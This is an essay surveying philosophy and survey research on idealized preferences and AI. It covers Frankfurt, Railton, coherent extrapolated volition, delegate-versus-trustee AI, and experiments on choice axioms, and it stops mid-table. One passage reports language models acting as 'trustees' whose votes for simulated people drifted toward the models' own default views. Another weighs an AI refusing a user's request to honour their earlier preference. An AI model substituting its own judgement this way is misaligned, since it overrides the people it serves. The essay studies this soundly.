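# How people want their own preferences idealized before an AI serves them

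## What does it mean to idealize a person's preferences?

Idealizing a person's preferences means replacing the ones they have now with the ones they would have after some correction, such as more information, more consistency or more time to think. Philosophers took up the idea to explain what makes something good for a person. It now matters in practice to people who build AI systems, because a system that serves someone needs some record of what that person wants, and different records disagree. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes current training methods as relying on revealed preferences, meaning what people's choices show they want. Ideal preferences, by contrast, are the ones people would have if they were rational and informed.

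A commuter opens a news app on the train and sees a celebrity paternity scandal and a report on the city budget. They tap the scandal, as they do most mornings, but wish they wanted to read the budget report instead. Their desire for gossip is a first-order preference, a desire for some thing or outcome. Their wish to want the report instead is a second-order preference, a desire about their own desires.

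The distinction between first-order desires and desires about those desires comes from Frankfurt (1971), *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt thought that the ability to take sides among one's own desires sets persons apart from other creatures. Wanting to have a desire doesn't always mean wanting to act on it. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients, but have no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt therefore used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His unwilling addict takes the drug but wants the craving to lose, his willing addict is delighted with the craving, and his "wanton" addict never considers which desire should win. A Pomona College course page on the article raises two lasting doubts about the theory: a person might sometimes be freer acting on the first-order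 desire, and it is unclear why the series should stop at the second order.

People who tap the same gossip headline may differ in whether they endorse their preference for gossip, meaning that they approve of it on consideration. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches a video for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy such videos, may think them a waste of time, may have hated every second, or may have stopped scrolling because a spouse was talking. A recommendation algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from watch time alone. Researchers need other evidence to find out whether a person endorses a preference.

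### Six corrections that can disagree

Writers on idealization usually have more than one correction in mind. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on theories of idealization, lists several, including intelligence, willpower, dispassion, empathy, consistency and the removal of attitudes the person does not endorse. Each could change the commuter's morning in a different way.

| Correction | What it changes | What the commuter might then do |
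|---|---|---|
| Adding information | Beliefs about the options | Learn that the scandal story is invented, and lose interest in it |
| Removing inconsistency | Choices that do not fit together | Give up one of several clashing choices, possibly keeping the gossip |
| Removing prejudice | Unfair reactions to people or groups | Read a columnist they used to skip because of a foreign surname |
| Calming fear | Dread or alarm | Stop checking crime reports, and have more time for gossip |
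| Resisting impulse | Which want wins in the moment | Read the budget report |
| Allowing time to think | Possibly any want, second-order ones included | Decide that gossip on a train is harmless, and stop wishing to read about budgets |

Inconsistency is the oddest of these because removing it settles so little. Suppose the commuter picks the gossip over the budget report, the budget report over a long piece on flood defences, and the flood piece over the gossip. These choices run in a circle. They break a choice axiom, a general rule of consistency under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. Reversing any one of the three choices would fix this, and the axiom gives no reason to reverse one rather than another. Reversing the first puts the budget report on top, reversing the second puts the flood piece on top, and reversing the third puts the gossip on top.

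Resisting impulse and taking time to think seem similar, but they can lead to opposite results. A commuter who wants to read serious news resists impulse by acting on that wish. After a week of thought, the commuter might give up the wish if they realize it came from somebody else's idea of how an educated adult behaves.

Many definitions combine several corrections. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. This is a sensible description of a better feed, but if someone approves of the whole definition, we can't tell which corrections they want. They may well want to know more without wanting anyone to strengthen their self-control.

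### Why philosophers idealize

Philosophers began correcting preferences to address a problem in subjective theories of well-being. On these theories, something is good for a person because that person wants it in the right way. But people's present wants can be a poor guide to what would benefit them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the standard examples. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it.

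The usual remedy is a full-information account, on which a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. Richard Brandt's 1979 version tests desires through a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts a desire with the relevant information, at the right moment, to see whether it survives. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) built a more elaborate version. He imagined giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of their own body, mind, history and circumstances. A's good then depends on what this idealized person, A+, would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

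Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ would want for themselves, because A may badly need information that A+, who already knows everything, has no use for. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make this worse. Knowing this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful. This is in effect a second-order preference held by a better-informed version of the same person. Railton admitted that one of his arguments that the question has a definite answer works only if the order in which the person learns things makes no difference.

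David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005, which Sobel explains using Enoch's example of a watch. People check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to fix. Similarly, if a person's wants are what make things good for them, there seems to be no reason to correct those wants. Sobel answers with the example of a taste test. Someone looking for their favourite ice cream will clean their palate between flavours and try each one equally hungry, so that they respond to the ice cream and not to toothpaste. They can do this without supposing that the right answer exists before they taste.

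Sobel's answer seems right to me for information and experience. It gives much weaker support for removing a prejudice or calming a fear, since a well-informed person can still have either.

Railton accepted a consequence of this kind, allowing that some people might have objective interests in things that others find repulsive. He based the objection to cruelty on morality rather than on the person's own good. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that the account can meet all of its aims even on its own terms.

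### From philosophy to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the idea to machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his volition. He proposed that a very powerful AI should start from the volition of humankind as a whole, meaning what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

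Several of the six corrections appear in this formula. Knowing more is added information, and thinking faster covers what an extra week of thought would bring. Being more the people we wished we were involves Frankfurt's distinction, and Yudkowsky writes that "We may want things we don't want to want." In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred gives a public-spirited reason, but his real motive is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow and believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. "Coherent" refers to agreement between people. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for self-contradiction within one person, such as wanting a banana only when you cannot have it.

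He also described how far a correction goes, which he called its distance. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument first, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought a helpful friend should stop at short distance, because people are bad at predicting each other's corrected wants and too fond of interfering. For an AI, he wanted distant future selves to be able to veto an action more easily than order one. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* records that he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, but later writers on AI still use it as a reference point.

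*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects idealization to an older argument about political representatives. A delegate does what the person now asks or would choose, while a trustee does what it judges to serve the person's longer-term interests. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, telling the electors of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his industry. Suppose a commuter clicks on gossip but asks for the budget report. A delegate would show gossip if it copied the clicks, or the budget report if it followed the request. A trustee might pick an article on pensions that the commuter had never thought of wanting.

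An AI that idealizes someone's preferences may be acting as a delegate or a trustee. If the commuter chooses the correction and can check the result, the AI is still following the commuter's instructions. If the AI decides which correction the commuter needs, it is acting as a trustee, and its own opinions can influence the result. Fulay and colleagues found signs of this when they had four language models, all now superseded, vote on behalf of a hundred invented Americans. As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote. As trustees, they estimated how each outcome would affect the person over time. Average support for increasing immigration was 59% under the delegate instructions and 92% when the trustee votes gave most weight to the long term, close to the models' own default position. On restricting carbon emissions, where experts largely agree, support rose from 75% to nearly 100%.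 The experiment cannot show whether this rise reflects expertise or bias, because the models' defaults already matched the experts on every issue where experts largely agree. The researchers also did not ask real people which vote they would endorse.

### Four ways to measure endorsement

The simplest way to learn whether people endorse a preference is to ask them. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed 898 people posts of 52 news articles and asked two questions about each, answered on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" The difference between the two answers gives the size and direction of the gap between actual and ideal preferences for each article, which clicks can't show. It doesn't show which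 correction people had in mind when they read the word "ideally". Most people also know which answer sounds better, and they can give it without having to act on it.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers by asking young adults to design a news feed for an imaginary person. This helps somewhat, but it measures what people think is suitable for somebody else. The 20 interviews also cannot show how common the gap between stated and revealed preferences is, because the researchers screened out people who did not have one.

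Offering people a rule is closer to what an AI would do. A researcher describes a rule, such as a choice axiom or "show me the news before the gossip", and asks whether the person wants it to choose for them. If the rule then decides something real, such as which bet the person plays for money, the person has a reason to answer carefully. Accepting a rule shows that people approve of it in general, but they might not approve after seeing it overturn a choice they cared about. Some people will also accept any rule that sounds reasonable. Researchers can check for this by offering a rule that there is no good reason to follow and counting how many people accept it.

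Another approach is to show people their own choices, point out where these conflict with each other or with a rule they have accepted, and let them revise. This is the only one of the four methods that shows the person both sides of the conflict at once. The commuter may change the choice, drop the rule, or leave both standing. But pointing out a conflict implies that it needs fixing, and some people will revise just to please the experimenter. Reflection can also create the preference it was meant to uncover. Railton warned in a footnote that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the ones expressed. Brown imagines a lawyer who starts to want a painter's life only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself practising law. A revised answer is therefore evidence of what the person thinks after that particular conversation, and a different conversation might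 have led to a different answer.

Finally, researchers can watch whether people use commitment devices, which limit their own later choices. Brown reports an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who gave smartphone users screen-time limits that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Binding oneself is stronger evidence than a survey answer, but this method works best for impulses people can foresee. People can't guard against a prejudice they have never noticed. Refusals are harder to interpret, because someone who sets no limit may be content with their habits, underestimate the next temptation, or simply want to be able to change their mind.

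## Do people say they want an AI to follow what they would want on reflection?

To some extent they do, but the most direct evidence is from 2022. In a survey that year, Americans were more favourable overall to an AI that did what its users would do if they had a very long time to think than to one that followed its users' present values. In a separate survey from the same year, people were much less favourable to the same ways of making decisions when AIs rather than humans used them.

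Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, suggested that people might support an AI that follows a reflection procedure, meaning a specified way of reaching better-considered views, such as long thought or debate. People who disagree about abortion might still agree on how to settle the question, and would then have less reason to compete for control of AI. The researchers tested this in three US surveys, all run before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so most participants had probably never talked to a capable chatbot.

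### Five instructions for a very capable AI

The most direct survey of this question appeared in March 2023. The researchers asked 1,000 people to imagine an AI smarter than any human, neither good nor evil, and very good at carrying out the intent of its instructions. It had three possible roles. As a personal assistant, it would answer questions such as whether it was morally acceptable for the user to have an abortion, and could buy furniture with the user's credit card. As a government adviser, it would help set policy and draft laws. As a robot employee, it could start a company or build a suspension bridge.

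In four trial runs, the researchers explained such machines to people and asked for examples of what the AI could and could not do. The answers showed that people had misunderstood. The researchers ran the full survey only after a fifth version of the explanation worked.

The researchers tested five instructions in each role, asking people both how the AI should be designed and how much they would trust an AI designed that way. They plotted the average answers. *Aligned with who*, a summary of the results, includes a reader's ranking of the instructions based on those plots.

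| Instruction to the AI | Whose judgement it would follow | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Think about many possible outcomes and take the action it believes best for society | Its own | 1 |
| Ask a wide range of people what they prefer | The public's | 2 (about equal) |
| Do what it believes its users would do "if they had a very long time to think about it" | Its users' later judgement, as the AI predicts it | 2 (about equal) |
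| Follow only its users' values | Its users' present judgement | 4 |
| Follow whatever instructions its maker wants | The company's | 5 |

The gap in support between following what users would want after long thought and following their present values is the closest thing here to a test of idealization, because both instructions concern the same users. But the government adviser complicates the comparison. Following users' present values was popular for the other roles but not for that one. People may have disliked officials writing their own values into law, which is different from wanting officials to think for longer. Some of the overall lead for long thought may therefore come from that one role.

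The top-ranked instruction, to pursue the "best societal outcome", doesn't idealize anyone's preferences. An assistant following it might suggest nursing to a user who asks for career advice because hospitals are short of nurses, even if no amount of thought would make the user want to be a nurse. An assistant that predicted the user's considered wishes might suggest carpentry instead. People who rated the instruction highly may not have had such cases in mind, and the phrase "best societal outcome" is hard to object to.

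The researchers were cautiously optimistic and argued that developers should give AIs a method for finding good values rather than a fixed set of current ones. Participants gave the company's wishes very low scores, especially when asked about trust, so they clearly weren't approving everything they read.

### Approving of a procedure but not its result

An AI that acts on someone's reflective judgement will sometimes do things that the person now opposes. The researchers' earliest survey tested how people react to this conflict, although its questions were about social policy and did not mention AI. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe recruited about 1,000 US workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and first asked about their moral beliefs. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed.

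Participants then said how much they agreed that good social policy comes from each of seven procedures: democracy, world-class experts, maximizing happiness, maximizing consent, friends and family, long thought, and debate between well-intentioned experts. Agreement rose when they imagined a future society where everyone was brilliant, well educated and well intentioned. It fell when the researchers added that the procedure would reach the opposite of the participant's own view, and fell further when the disagreement was about abortion. Even then, average agreement stayed positive for every procedure except friends and family.

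Thinking for a long time was one of the more popular procedures, and its score was nearly the same in the ordinary version of the question and the version about the ideal society. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe suggested that people may expect long thought to improve values no matter who does the thinking.

However, the vast majority of these people thought that the procedures would produce results a bit closer to their own views. More than 80% said they were unlikely to change their mind on a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who thought early abortion acceptable said they would still think so if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. People's support for long reflection is therefore weak evidence that they would accept conclusions they now reject.

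Hobbhahn and Landgrebe checked whether this expectation explained the approval. People who expected a procedure to favour their view did tend to agree with it more, but every correlation was below 0.5, so the expectation statistically explained less than a quarter of the variation in agreement. However, if nearly everyone expects to be proved right, the expectation could raise nearly everyone's approval, and this would not show up in the correlations because they only reflect differences between people.

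Telling people that their side would lose on abortion is a better test, since it removes everyone's expectation of winning. Participants still approved, though less strongly. But some may not have taken the premise seriously. Someone who finds abortion obviously acceptable may be unable to imagine wise, kind and well-informed people deciding that it isn't.

Survey participants also tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which is called acquiescence. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe acknowledged this problem. Across seven procedures and four scenarios, 27 of the 28 averages were on the side of agreement. The survey didn't include an obviously bad procedure, such as tossing a coin, so we can't tell how much participants would have agreed with one.

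In a follow-up survey, the researchers reversed the order of the answers for some participants and asked others how good the results would be instead of whether they agreed. Neither change made much difference, which is some evidence that participants weren't simply agreeing with whatever statement they were given. People may still lean towards the positive end of either scale. That would raise all the averages together, so it casts more doubt on the finding that approval stayed positive than on the findings about what lowered it.

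### When AIs make the decisions

In the follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe also asked participants to imagine a society in which every decision maker was a "benevolent AI". These AIs were smarter than the smartest people today and better educated than professors. They considered all perspectives and intended to find the best solution. Agreement with the procedures was much lower than for the ideal human society. The researchers concluded that people will give power to a procedure as long as they think trustworthy humans control it.

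The two versions differed in more than the switch from humans to AIs, which Hobbhahn and Landgrebe treated as the only difference. In the human version, everyone in society is brilliant and has their physical needs met, while in the AI version only the decision makers are brilliant and nobody's needs are mentioned. It is also hard to picture what democracy means where AIs make all the decisions. The two sets of answers came from different surveys, but this probably matters less because the original questions got similar answers both times. These differences could explain part of the fall but seem unlikely to explain all of it.

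Agreement also fell when the researchers gave human decision makers different political or moral views from the participant's, and when they reminded participants that people have flaws. Some of the resistance to AI may come from the same concerns.

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports evidence of an "AI penalty". People who saw little benefit in AI were less willing to join a public deliberation that used AI than one run by humans, while people who thought AI very beneficial were about equally willing to join either. If this holds more widely, people's resistance to AI making decisions depends on their opinion of AI, and could weaken as opinions change.

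The two surveys that mention AI seem to conflict. In one, people's favourite instruction gave the AI the most discretion, and in the other, they didn't want AIs deciding. *Aligned with who* notes this and suggests that people may have disliked the idea of a world where AIs make all the decisions, or that the difference may be noise. Another possible reason is that the survey about instructions took the AI's existence for granted, so respondents could think it should follow people's considered wishes even if they would prefer not to have it.

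### From approving of reflection to accepting its results

Hobbhahn and colleagues took their results as evidence that people may support aligning AIs to a reflection procedure. That is a reasonable reading of what people say they favour, but it is a much bigger step to conclude that people would accept an AI's judgement about what they themselves would want on reflection.

Social policy has to settle disagreements between people, and most adults are used to living under laws they voted against. Choosing what one person reads doesn't require a procedure for settling disagreements. A participant could therefore support long thought as a way of making abortion law but resent an assistant that used it to choose their news.

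The AI would also have to predict the result of the reflection, since the person hasn't done it. Someone who spends a year thinking about a career learns the reasons for their choice. If an AI predicts that choice on the first day, the person gets the conclusion without working through the reasons, and can't easily tell whether it is a good prediction or the AI's own opinion. If the person can't check the prediction, the AI is acting as a trustee, not a delegate. None of the three surveys asked people how they would react to a prediction they found baffling.

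Participants also had nothing at stake. People who accept losing an argument about abortion in a questionnaire might campaign against the outcome if the law really changed. All the participants lived in the US, and the Mechanical Turk sample wasn't nationally representative. Most people in that sample rated their own moral thinking as average or better. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe thought this might be overconfidence, or a sign that the sample was unusually well educated.

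### What people ask for in their own words

The 2025 and 2026 surveys below show how much discretion people want an AI to have, and sometimes what people ask for when they aren't given a list of options. None of them repeats the question about long thought.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, in which English-speaking online workers described in two to five sentences how an AI should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value appeared in as many as a quarter of the answers. The researchers counted only nine requests for wisdom. About 18% objected to an AI that pushes a position or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

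Some people distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. One wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and another didn't want the AI to sound human "unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many people made this distinction. The question had invited people to describe different behaviour for different contexts.

In both examples, the user's latest request overrides the standing rule. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to protect them from their impulses. Suppose the commuter makes the budget report the default and then, half asleep, asks for the celebrity scandal. An AI that follows the default unless told otherwise will show the scandal. To act on the commuter's considered preference, it would have to refuse. Some participants wrote absolute rules, such as never recommending anything illegal, but these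 restrict the AI and don't hold users to their earlier choices.

People may also reject in practice what they request in general. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 of the conversations that PRISM participants had with AI models and found two in which the user preferred the answer with the most factual errors. Another user, who might well have asked for a truthful AI, asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed accurate answers as propaganda. Adding information is probably the easiest correction to endorse, yet someone can approve of it and still reject the result. A sample of 50 is too small to show how often this happens.

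The written answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind" preferences. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) has a similar limitation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative responses to difficult prompts, and they agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the same responses using the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. But participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and OpenAI acknowledged that better methods would need to allow more time for deliberation, so the 80% figure mostly reflects first reactions.

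Even one further question can change what people say they want. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company's AI model Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in December 2025. Many began by asking for help with productivity, but other aims emerged when Claude asked what this would make possible for them. Someone who wanted to automate email, for example, might turn out to want more time with family. This was a very modest reflection procedure, and people may have come up with a deeper reason because the interviewer seemed to expect one.

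About 14% of those users mainly wanted AI to help them grow or change as people, which is close to asking for help with a second-order preference. About 22% worried about losing autonomy, for instance if AIs made decisions without oversight. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so the general public may differ.

### How much people want to hand over

Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a nationally representative survey of 51,993 Americans, carried out in November and December 2025. It included people who never use AI. About 56% worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. Nearly half did not want AI involved in their own work, even on the tasks they thought it did best. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts to do so. This low trust fits the low ranking of the company's wishes in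 2022. It could also make people doubt a company's AI when it tells them what they would want on reflection.

Attitudes may have changed as people have used AI more. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of those who used AI at work every day worried about dependence on it, compared with 62% of those who never did, but less worried people may use it more. However, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human in future. The researchers had measured this immediately afterwards, so they went on to study how a month of daily AI use changes people's preferences. The experiments are a reason not to assume that people would answer the 2022 questions the same way today.

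In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. Between April and July 2026, each person judged nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. People gave the AI the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest (1.51), and almost a third of the answers there were "none".

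Most participants used language models often, and 62% had a positive view of AI. They still trusted an AI agent less than a human worker, with average ratings of 3.02 and 3.41 on a five-point scale, and rated a team of a human and an AI at 3.43. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more of the task, while those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted it to do less. The tasks were hypothetical, so the answers could change after a real agent made a mistake, such as booking the wrong flight.

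Wheeler and colleagues describe a common wish for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person approves important steps. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The label may overstate how many people said this. Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person, though other participants may have taken this for granted. The researchers asked for these answers only from people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the task.

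Requests for help or collaboration were far more common, appearing in 66% of written answers overall and 92% of those about support with emotional distress. One participant wanted "a sounding board" that could offer new ways of looking at problems. An AI in that role helps someone reflect and reach their own conclusion, instead of doing the thinking for them by predicting the conclusion and acting on it.

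## Do people want their inconsistent choices corrected?

Inconsistency is probably the easiest thing to correct in a laboratory, because researchers can find a contradiction between two of someone's choices without deciding what that person ought to want, and then ask the person what to do about it. Economists and psychologists have run experiments like this since the 1960s, mostly with gambles. Most people approve of at least some rules of consistency when they consider them in general, but the evidence is divided on what they want when a rule conflicts with a choice they have already made. In the best-known experiment, people who resolved such a conflict usually sided with the rule, while in a recent variation they more often sided with their choice.

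### Transitivity and dominance

The commuter whose choices of article ran in a circle broke a choice axiom called transitivity. Breaking it can cost money. Suppose they would pay a penny to swap any article for one they prefer. Starting with the gossip, they would pay to move to the flood piece, then to the budget report, and then back to the gossip, ending up with the same article and three pence less.

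First-order stochastic dominance is an axiom about gambles. One gamble dominates another if, for every sum of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that sum or more, and for at least one sum it gives a better chance. Someone who follows the axiom always picks the dominant gamble. Few people would object to this, but it is easy to miss which gamble is dominant. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked students to choose between gambles like these:

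| Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $2 |
| 5% chance of $16 | 5% chance of $3 |
| 85% chance of $19 | 90% chance of $19 |

Gamble B dominates gamble A. B gives a 95% chance of at least $3, against 90% for A, and a 90% chance of $19, against 85% for A. Both give a 90% chance of at least $16. A still looks better because the top and bottom rows of the two gambles are similar, while the middle row offers $16 in A and $3 in B.

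Anyone who follows expected utility theory, economists' standard theory of rational choice under risk, obeys both of these axioms and a more controversial one called independence. Suppose you prefer one gamble to another, and then learn that a coin toss will decide whether you play. On heads you play the gamble you picked, and on tails you get the same fixed prize whichever you picked. Under independence, the coin toss should not change your pick.

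### Early experiments

Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, noticed that some of his own choices broke its axioms. He changed those choices and wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error." Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) tested whether business executives would do the same. They made choices, read arguments for and against the axioms, and then talked with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. By the end, most of their choices fitted the axioms, but later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the conversation.

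Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) used written arguments instead and got a different result. Few of their 29 participants changed their hypothetical choices. In a second experiment, people rated the argument against independence as more convincing than the argument for it, even on a problem where most of them had followed the axiom. By contrast, Tversky had found in 1969 that students often made circular choices but endorsed transitivity once someone pointed out the circularity. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball review these experiments in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020) and conclude that the results on independence are mixed.

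Nobody asked participants beforehand whether they accepted the axiom as a general rule, which is a weakness of this approach. Someone who changes their choice after an expert explains a rule may agree with it, or may just be embarrassed.

### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck dealt with this problem by running their experiment in three stages. The 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

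In the first stage, participants looked at 18 rules, which the researchers explained with diagrams of coloured circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or make the choice themselves. Under transitivity, for example, if a participant picked A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C for them. Participants did not know which gambles the rule would apply to. The researchers paid each person according to one randomly selected decision, so accepting a bad rule could cost money.

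Six of the rules were axioms, including transitivity, dominance and independence. Another six were "control" axioms that reversed them. Under reversed transitivity, someone who picked A over B and B over C would get C rather than A. People who accept this rule are probably confused, eager to please or trying to save effort. The last six rules were meaningless and were included to make it harder to notice that the others came in opposite pairs.

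People accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed versions about 10% of the time. Dominance was the most popular, at 90%, and 83% accepted transitivity. These figures are impressive because people generally dislike letting something else choose for them. The figures are good evidence that people will sometimes let an automatic procedure keep their choices consistent. But this procedure was very simple, and participants could see exactly how it worked. With transitivity, it kept the first two choices and only filled in the third. People would need more trust to let a machine reverse a choice they had already made.

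In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles. The researchers had picked gambles that had led people to break the axioms in earlier experiments. Wanting to follow an axiom did not help people follow it. People broke an axiom 30% of the time if they had accepted it and 24% if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Of those who had accepted dominance, 85% broke it at least once.

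In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the gambles they had picked. They could drop the rule, change their gambles, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| What participants did | Conflicts with an axiom (468) | Conflicts with a reversed axiom (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their gambles to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
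| Left the conflict standing | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. Participants were much more likely to drop a reversed axiom than an original one, which supports this interpretation. If they had deferred to anything that looked like a rule, they would have treated both kinds alike.

People's responses differed greatly between axioms. In conflicts with transitivity, they changed their gambles 66% of the time and dropped the axiom only 5% of the time. In conflicts with dominance, they changed their gambles 29% of the time, dropped the axiom 21% of the time and left the conflict unresolved 49% of the time. The dominance result is odd, since more people had accepted dominance than any other axiom. They may have liked the general idea but not understood why it counted against the gamble they had picked.

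People may have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. Participants left 31% unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, the figure rose more clearly, from 33% to 65%. Some people may also have been happy to leave the conflicts as they were. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued in 2009 that it is natural to accept a rule and still depart from it in a particular case. For example, someone can believe in keeping to a budget and not regret buying an expensive coat.

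A shorter online experiment with 500 people gives more reason for caution. It tested only independence, which 75% accepted, while 25% accepted its reverse. When people's gambles conflicted with independence, they changed the gambles 31% of the time and dropped the axiom 24% of the time. When their gambles conflicted with the reversed axiom, the figures were 31% and 22%. So people in this sample who changed their gambles to fit independence may not have found it especially compelling. Nielsen and Rehbeck think online participants paid less attention, which would make all their answers more random.

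The online participants also took a short test of whether they stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit the independence axiom in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If changing one's gambles were simply a sign of thinking harder, the more reflective participants should have done it more. Perhaps some people use a rule as a tiebreaker when they find a choice difficult. One participant wrote that the gambles that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose".

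### A reason to break the rule

Benjamin and colleagues argue that this experiment made the axioms look too attractive, because a simple, explicit rule can be seductive and nothing reminded participants why they might want to break it. The reversed axioms don't solve this problem, because a silly alternative doesn't give participants a reason to reject a sensible rule.

Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse raised another objection in 2025. Only people who had accepted an axiom could revise their choices, so the results left out anyone who had rejected it and then deliberately broken it. In experiments published in 2024 and 2025, Humphrey and Kruse showed people statements that challenged a choice they had just made, then let them change it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often stuck with choices that broke the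 axioms. This supports what Slovic and Tversky had found with 29 people and imaginary money.

Herweg and colleagues give an example of why someone might deliberately violate even the dominance principle. A computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and the same number determines what both gambles, L1 and L2, would pay.

| Chance | L1 pays | L2 pays | Better gamble in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 | L2, by €9 |
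| 20% | €30 | €9 | L1, by €21 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 | L1, by €9 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 | L2, by €30 |

L1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, in the second and third cases. L2 has a 58% chance of paying that much, in the first, second and fourth cases. Each gamble has a 20% chance of paying €30. L1 is therefore dominant, and it pays €9.78 on average, 36 cents more than L2.

But someone who picks L1 has a 20% chance of winning nothing and knowing that L2 would have paid €30. With L2, the most they can miss out on is €21. Whether this is a good enough reason to pick L2 depends on how regret grows with the amount missed. If missing €30 feels ten times as bad as missing €3, L1 is still the better choice, because someone who picks it misses out on €7.62 on average, compared with €7.98 for L2. If regret instead grows with the square of the amount, so that missing €30 feels a hundred times as bad as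 missing €3, the average regret score is about 195 for L1 and 122 for L2, which makes L2 the better choice. Someone who feels this way could understand that L1 has better odds and still be willing to give up 36 cents on average to avoid the worst regret.

In 1992, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered 90 people a version of this choice with prizes that were a third as large and in pounds. 42% of them chose the dominated gamble, L2. Some of those people may not have noticed that L1 was dominant, so the result doesn't show that they were avoiding regret. Economists also disagree about whether avoiding regret is rational.

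### The Bonn experiment

Herweg and colleagues kept the three stages of the Ohio experiment but changed much of what happened in them. Their main results come from 237 people, mostly students, at the University of Bonn in 2022.

| Ohio experiment | Bonn experiment | How the change could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms appeared among reversed and meaningless rules | Only axioms appeared | Axioms no longer look good by comparison |
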